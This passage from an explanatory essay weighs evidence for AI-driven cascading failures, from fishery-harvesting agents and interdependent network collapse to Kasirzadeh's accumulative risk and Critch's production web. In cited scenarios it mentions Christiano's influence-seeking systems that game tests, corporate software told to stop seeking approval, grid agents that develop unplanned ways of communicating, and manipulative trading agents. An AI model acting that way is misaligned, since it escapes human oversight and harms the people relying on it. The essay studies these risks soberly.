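where d is 1 divided by the discount factor, minus 1. With a factor of 0.99, the agent should leave 487 tonnes, close to the level that gives the largest sustainable catch. With 0.9, it should leave 361. With 0.7, it should catch every fish at once, because even at the fastest possible growth rate, a tonne left in the water becomes only 1.4 tonnes next year, which is worth 0.98 tonnes today.

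An agent that fishes a stock to collapse because its objective heavily discounts future catches has optimised that objective correctly. A company with a short fishing licence might do the same without AI. For a slower-growing species, even a discount factor of 0.9 can lead to collapse. A regulator assessing whether a harvest program is safe should therefore ask for its discount factor and its penalty for collapse before asking how accurate it is.

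### Monitoring and early warning

AI may be most helpful where it does not make the decisions. Galaz and colleagues list uses such as detecting unusual changes in land use and tracking the illegal wildlife trade. Paolo and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) used satellite images and deep learning to map ships at sea, and found that about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems. Managers need to know how many boats are fishing to set a safe quota, so this is field evidence of a benefit, though the study does not show that any fish stock recovered as a result.

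AI may also detect an approaching tipping point. Bury and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on simulated systems that were nearing different kinds of tipping point. They tested it on 268 data series from models and real systems, including ecological and climate systems. It gave more reliable warnings than the standard signs, such as rising variation. But a warning is useful only if there is time to act on it, and a fishery may have only one survey a year.

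A program that smooths out changes in a lake's phosphorus or a fishery's catch may also remove the variation that another program needs to detect danger. A manager could reduce this problem by controlling some lakes or fishing grounds less tightly and comparing them with the rest. This would also preserve some of the natural variation that Holling and Meffe wanted to protect.

No AI system set a real quota in these studies, and none of the studies measured how AI advice changed a real ecosystem's resilience. A fishery agency could begin to test this at little risk by having an agent recommend a quota each year while officials still set the actual one. After several years, the agency would know how often the agent recommended a higher quota than the officials set, and whether its recommendations became more cautious when surveys found fewer fish. Learning whether the agent could prevent a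 collapse would take much longer, because a stock like the one in the first example can decline for decades while every catch meets its target.

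## Could linked failures become a global catastrophe?

A collapsed fishery can ruin a coastal region, but it does not stop banks from paying one another or cut off another country's electricity. The crashes, blackouts and ordering swings of recent decades also stayed mostly within one kind of network. Several writers on AI risk argue that future failures could link up across networks and cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. They rely on scenarios, and separate work in network theory gives their concern some mathematical support. There is reasonable evidence for the early steps of these scenarios but almost none for the final steps.

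### Accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. Decisive risk is the usual account of an AI catastrophe, in which a single superintelligent system escapes human control. In the accumulative version, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years, until a shock it would once have survived causes permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a major effect.

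The paper's main scenario is set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and rival blocs led by the US and China run separate technological and financial systems. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust official information, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

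Much of the damage in this story happens before the attack, so the story is more useful for showing how harms might combine than for judging how likely that is. The division between the two blocs could also limit how far some failures spread, though Kasirzadeh treats it only as a source of instability. If the blocs really use separate systems, a faulty update or a weakness in one bloc's software need not affect the other's.

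The hypothesis also doesn't specify how much disruption would lead to collapse. Kasirzadeh leaves that question to later work, and proposes simulations and monitoring to find early warning signs. Without a threshold, nobody can distinguish a society close to collapse from one with serious problems it can recover from.

### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a catastrophe that no single person or machine causes. Companies adopt software that does most of a manager's job. Those that refuse fall behind, so almost all automate. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, too fast for regulators to follow, and form a "production web" that no longer needs human workers. At first, people enjoy cheap goods. Eventually the companies use up or destroy things that people need but machines do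 not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, software replaces managers first, in another it replaces engineers first, and in a third the banks automate instead of being bypassed. The outcome is the same because competition drives every version. Critch compares this to how a group walking to a restaurant still gets there if one member wanders off or someone else takes the lead. Correcting a single company's software would therefore not be enough to prevent the outcome.

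Shareholders also need air and water, so software that served them faithfully would protect both. But a board may tell its software to stop asking for approval, because rivals whose software does not ask move faster. Each such concession makes the company a little less responsive to its owners. All the boards might prefer to slow down together, but any that did so alone would fall behind. Fishing fleets have often had the same bargaining problem. However, the scenario requires companies and governments to keep failing to reach an agreement even after the danger has become obvious to everyone.

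### Goals that are easy to measure

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) notes that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. A police force can learn by experiment how to reduce reported crime, but one way to do so is to discourage people from reporting it. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between what is easy to measure and what people want. Unlike a narrow metric, which leaves out harm to others, a bad proxy such as reported crime eventually fails even the people who chose it.

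In this account, people correct the proxies for a while, until the system becomes too complex for them to reason about. Companies then make profits by manipulating their customers, and advisers persuade investors that their money is doing good. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong.

The second part of Christiano's account describes a more sudden failure. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence, since performing well in tests would help them gain it. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could then push some automated systems into conditions they were not trained for. Their failures would worsen the disturbance and cause more systems to fail. Christiano calls this a "correlated automation failure", but says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems.

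### Which premises have evidence

| Scenario | Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulative risk | AI contributes to many separate harms | Good for some, such as fake images and surveillance |
| | These harms make one another worse | Plausible examples, but few measurements |
| | Society recovers less well after each disruption | None specific to AI |
| | A further shock causes permanent collapse | None |
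| Production web | Competition pushes companies to automate | Good |
| | Automated companies trade without human control | Little so far, since banks' agents rarely move money alone |
| | Governments cannot restrain them | Mixed, since rules often come late but do come |
| | Production destroys what people need to survive | Local examples without AI, such as overfishing |
| Measurable goals | Optimisers favour what is easy to measure | Good, including data centres' uptime and yearly catches |
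| | Stronger optimisation makes proxies fail | Some, in limited tasks |
| | People lose the ability to correct the proxies | None at the scale of a society |
| | Influence-seeking systems fail together | Hypothetical |

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain why evidence for the early premises does not carry over to the later ones. A local failure has to spread widely, attempts to stop it have to fail, and recovery has to fail, and each step needs its own argument. They also separate three outcomes that writers often conflate: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. A production web could cause the last of these while everyone was still alive and rich.

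### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) uses network theory to study how far a failure spreads through two networks that depend on each other. In its example, power stations supply electricity to the computers that control them. Each station is paired with one computer, and neither works without the other. To work, each must also be connected to the largest surviving part of its own network.

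The cascade has four steps:

1. Some power stations fail at random, and their computers fail with them.
2. The power network breaks into pieces. Stations outside the largest piece stop working, and so do their computers.
3. The loss of these computers breaks up the computer network. Computers outside its largest piece stop working, and so do their stations.
4. The power network breaks up further, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until no more stations or computers are cut off.

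The researchers solved this model exactly for random networks. Suppose each station or computer has four links on average within its own network. If a random share x of a network remains, the fraction g of the remainder that belongs to the largest piece satisfies

g = 1 − e^(−4xg)

At first, x equals p, the share that survived the initial failure. The share still working after each stage is x × g, and x becomes p × g for the next stage. The table applies this rule to two initial losses.

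| Stage | Still working after an initial loss of 30% | Still working after an initial loss of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Initial loss | 70% | 60% |
| 1 | 65% | 53% |
| 2 | 59% | 43% |
| 4 | 56% | 36% |
| 7 | 56% | 31% |
| 8 | 56% | 30% |
| 12 | 56% | 22% |
| 14 | 56% | 11% |
| 15 | 56% | 0% |

If a single network lost 40% initially, the failure would stop at stage 1, with 53% of the network still working. The working part would shrink gradually as the initial loss grew and disappear only at a loss of 75%. The paired networks collapse completely once the initial loss passes about 39%, even though 31% of each network survives just below that point.

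The cascade also slows down before it destroys everything. Around stage 7, the networks lose about 1.5 percentage points per stage, compared with 9 at stage 2 and 11 at the end. An operator who watched only the rate of new failures might conclude that the cascade was ending.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that paired networks were more vulnerable to random failures when the number of connections varied more between nodes, because a well-connected hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. In a single network, having a few such hubs usually makes random failures easier to withstand.

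### Partial dependence and backups

Few real networks depend on each other so completely. Some power stations can run without remote control, and some computers have batteries. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) therefore models two networks in which only some parts of each depend on the other. Below a certain level of dependence, the networks fail gradually instead of collapsing abruptly, although failures still pass back and forth between them.

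If every computer needs a station, the change comes when about 21% of the stations need a computer. With an average of four links per node, the computer network can then withstand an initial loss of about 54% of the stations, compared with 39% under full dependence. Backups that let most stations run without computers therefore help even if every computer still needs a station.

Geography may weaken this protection. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) considers networks laid out like a square grid of streets, where each point connects only to its neighbours. If two such networks depend on each other even slightly, any collapse is abrupt. Power lines and cables also follow geography, but many cover long distances, so the street grid is an extreme case.

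### Do real grids behave like the model?

The standard example of linked failure is the Italian blackout of September 2003. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) reports the explanation that power failures shut down communication switches, which left substations without control and caused more power failures. The paper also points out that real power and communication networks are not random, although the simplest models assume they are. The blackout began when a line in Switzerland went out of service and other lines into Italy became overloaded, so ordinary power flows explain at least part of it. Most of Italy had power again within a day.

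Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) challenge the abstract model most directly in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, arguing that it has the wrong mechanism. When a power line fails, its current moves to parallel lines, so the next failure may be hundreds of miles away. The model also leaves out how communication helps prevent failures, since a control centre that can see an overload can reduce demand before the line fails.

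Researchers simulated the Polish power grid, with 2,383 junctions, and linked a varying share of them to a communication network. They then disabled 5% of the junctions at random.

| Version | Effect of linking more junctions |
|---|---|
| Abstract model of mutual dependence | More vulnerable |
| Communications have reliable batteries | Less vulnerable |
| Communications may fail where power is cut | Less vulnerable |
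| A communication failure immediately stops the local power supply | More vulnerable |

Korkali and colleagues consider the last version unrealistic, because engineers design grids to avoid this kind of dependence. Their results make it hard to defend the general claim that linked networks are fragile. Fragility depends on whether losing one service immediately stops the other, which engineers can often prevent.

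However, the simulated control centre always chooses the best action it can. An AI controller could make the same links dangerous by sending harmful commands to every junction it could reach. The Polish simulation is therefore evidence for links that carry good decisions, but it does not measure how often the decisions would be good.

### Failures that spread between AI agents

Failures can also spread between AI agents that exchange messages. In a 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Lewis Hammond and colleagues distinguish agents that want the same thing but fail to coordinate, agents that come into conflict, and agents that cooperate against other people's interests. The risk factors they list include network effects and unstable dynamics, which tests of a single agent may not reveal. Darius and colleagues added scenarios, including one in which AI agents managing a smart grid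 develop unplanned ways of communicating. They wrote these scenarios to identify risks, not to measure how often such failures occur.

*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which between 100 and 2,000 agents exchange messages and trade for 30 simulated days. A few of the agents run a pump-and-dump scheme, talking up an asset to sell it at a higher price. The paper counts a collapse only if the false promotion spreads widely and the market suffers either severe mispricing or a severe shortage of liquidity.

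Collapse was rare with few manipulators but became common over a narrow range as their number rose. An even chance of collapse took about five manipulators (4.7%) in a society of 100 and about 44 (2.2%) in a society of 2,000. If the fitted trend continued to a million agents, which nobody has tested, it would take about 0.6%, or more than 5,000 manipulators. A fixed number of manipulators did less harm in a larger society, so the results do not suggest that one bad agent could bring down a worldwide society of agents.

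Making agents more willing to follow others hardly changed the result. Letting messages reach more agents made collapse more likely, which suggests that limiting reach would be a better safeguard than trying to make each agent more independent. The effect of size also appeared when fixed rules controlled the agents, so it does not seem to depend on language models. Because the simulation has only one market and ends after 30 days, it cannot test whether a failure would spread to other networks or how well the society would recover.

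### Why past cascades stopped

The historical record is the strongest evidence against a global collapse. Share prices recovered within minutes in May 2010. The Iberian blackout of April 2025 did not bring down the rest of Europe's grid, and most customers had electricity again by the next morning.

These failures stopped partly because they spread in different ways in different networks. High voltage can trip a power station but cannot directly damage a fish stock or a bank's balance sheet. A blackout affects those only more slowly, through effects such as lost income or spoiled food, and reserves of cash, fuel and food give people time to respond. Operators can also disconnect networks that are spreading a failure.

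People also repair things and find substitutes. Sienicki and Sienicki note that human populations live far apart and in different conditions, so some would probably adapt even to an extreme disaster. Recovery would need to restore only enough capacity for a worthwhile human future, not the same institutions.

Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected than earlier civilisations were, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic as a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic shows how fast disruption can spread, but it also counts against the claim that the damage would be permanent, since trade and production recovered while the virus was still circulating.

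AI could also speed up repairs. Korkali and colleagues simulated fast control that stopped cascades before they grew, and RTE's grid competitions produced encouraging results, but both findings come from simulations. An AI tool can help with recovery only if it still has electricity and a network connection.

### When several backups share one model

The most serious reply to these objections is that past recoveries relied on backups that failed independently, and shared AI could remove that independence. A hypothetical city has three ways to keep its hospitals supplied, each of which fails in 10% of emergencies. If they fail independently, all three fail together in 0.1% of emergencies.

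Now suppose that all three use the same AI model to plan their deliveries, and that a fault in the model stops them all in 2% of emergencies. Other faults become slightly rarer, so each backup still fails 10% of the time. All three fail together in about 2% of emergencies, twenty times as often as before. Testing each backup separately would still show a 10% failure rate.

Such a fault may also be hard to notice. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that similar agents can all reach the same wrong conclusion with high confidence, and that their agreement looks to a supervisor like successful cross-checking. If the people repairing the damage used the same model, they could misdiagnose the problem in the same way.

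This reply is convincing about the danger of shared backups, but it does not show that a global failure would be permanent. Many banks already use the same company's AI, yet most could presumably do without it for a while. The risk would be much greater if organisations dismissed the staff and dismantled the equipment that let them work without AI. Competition gives them a reason to do this, because unused backups cost money.

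### What would change each side's mind

Recovery times are probably the most useful evidence. Sceptics of these scenarios should become more worried if recovery from similar shocks took longer as organisations came to depend on AI, or if one AI fault disabled services in several sectors along with their backups. A large disruption that crossed sectors and left lasting damage would be stronger evidence. For the production web, a worrying sign would be a growing share of trade between companies that no person could stop, especially if governments had tried and failed to limit it.

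People who believe the scenarios should worry less if banks, grids and hospitals kept working through long AI outages and recovery times did not rise. They should also worry less if different sectors' AI systems rarely failed together, or if competing companies agreed on limits and kept to them.

A period with few failures would not rule out a global catastrophe. Christiano warns that a society that deals well with small failures may never get a medium-sized warning before a very large one. In Dobson and colleagues' model of power grids, a lack of small blackouts does not prove safety either. But if frequent failures and a lack of failures both count as support for the claim that linked failures could become a global catastrophe, no record of events can refute it.

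A government could get evidence sooner by asking hospitals, banks and grid operators in one region to work without AI for a day, first one sector at a time and then all together. If the joint exercise caused much more disruption than the separate ones combined, that would mean the sectors depend on one another's AI in ways that no single operator could see. If it did not, the case for a cascade across sectors would be weaker, at least for day-long outages.
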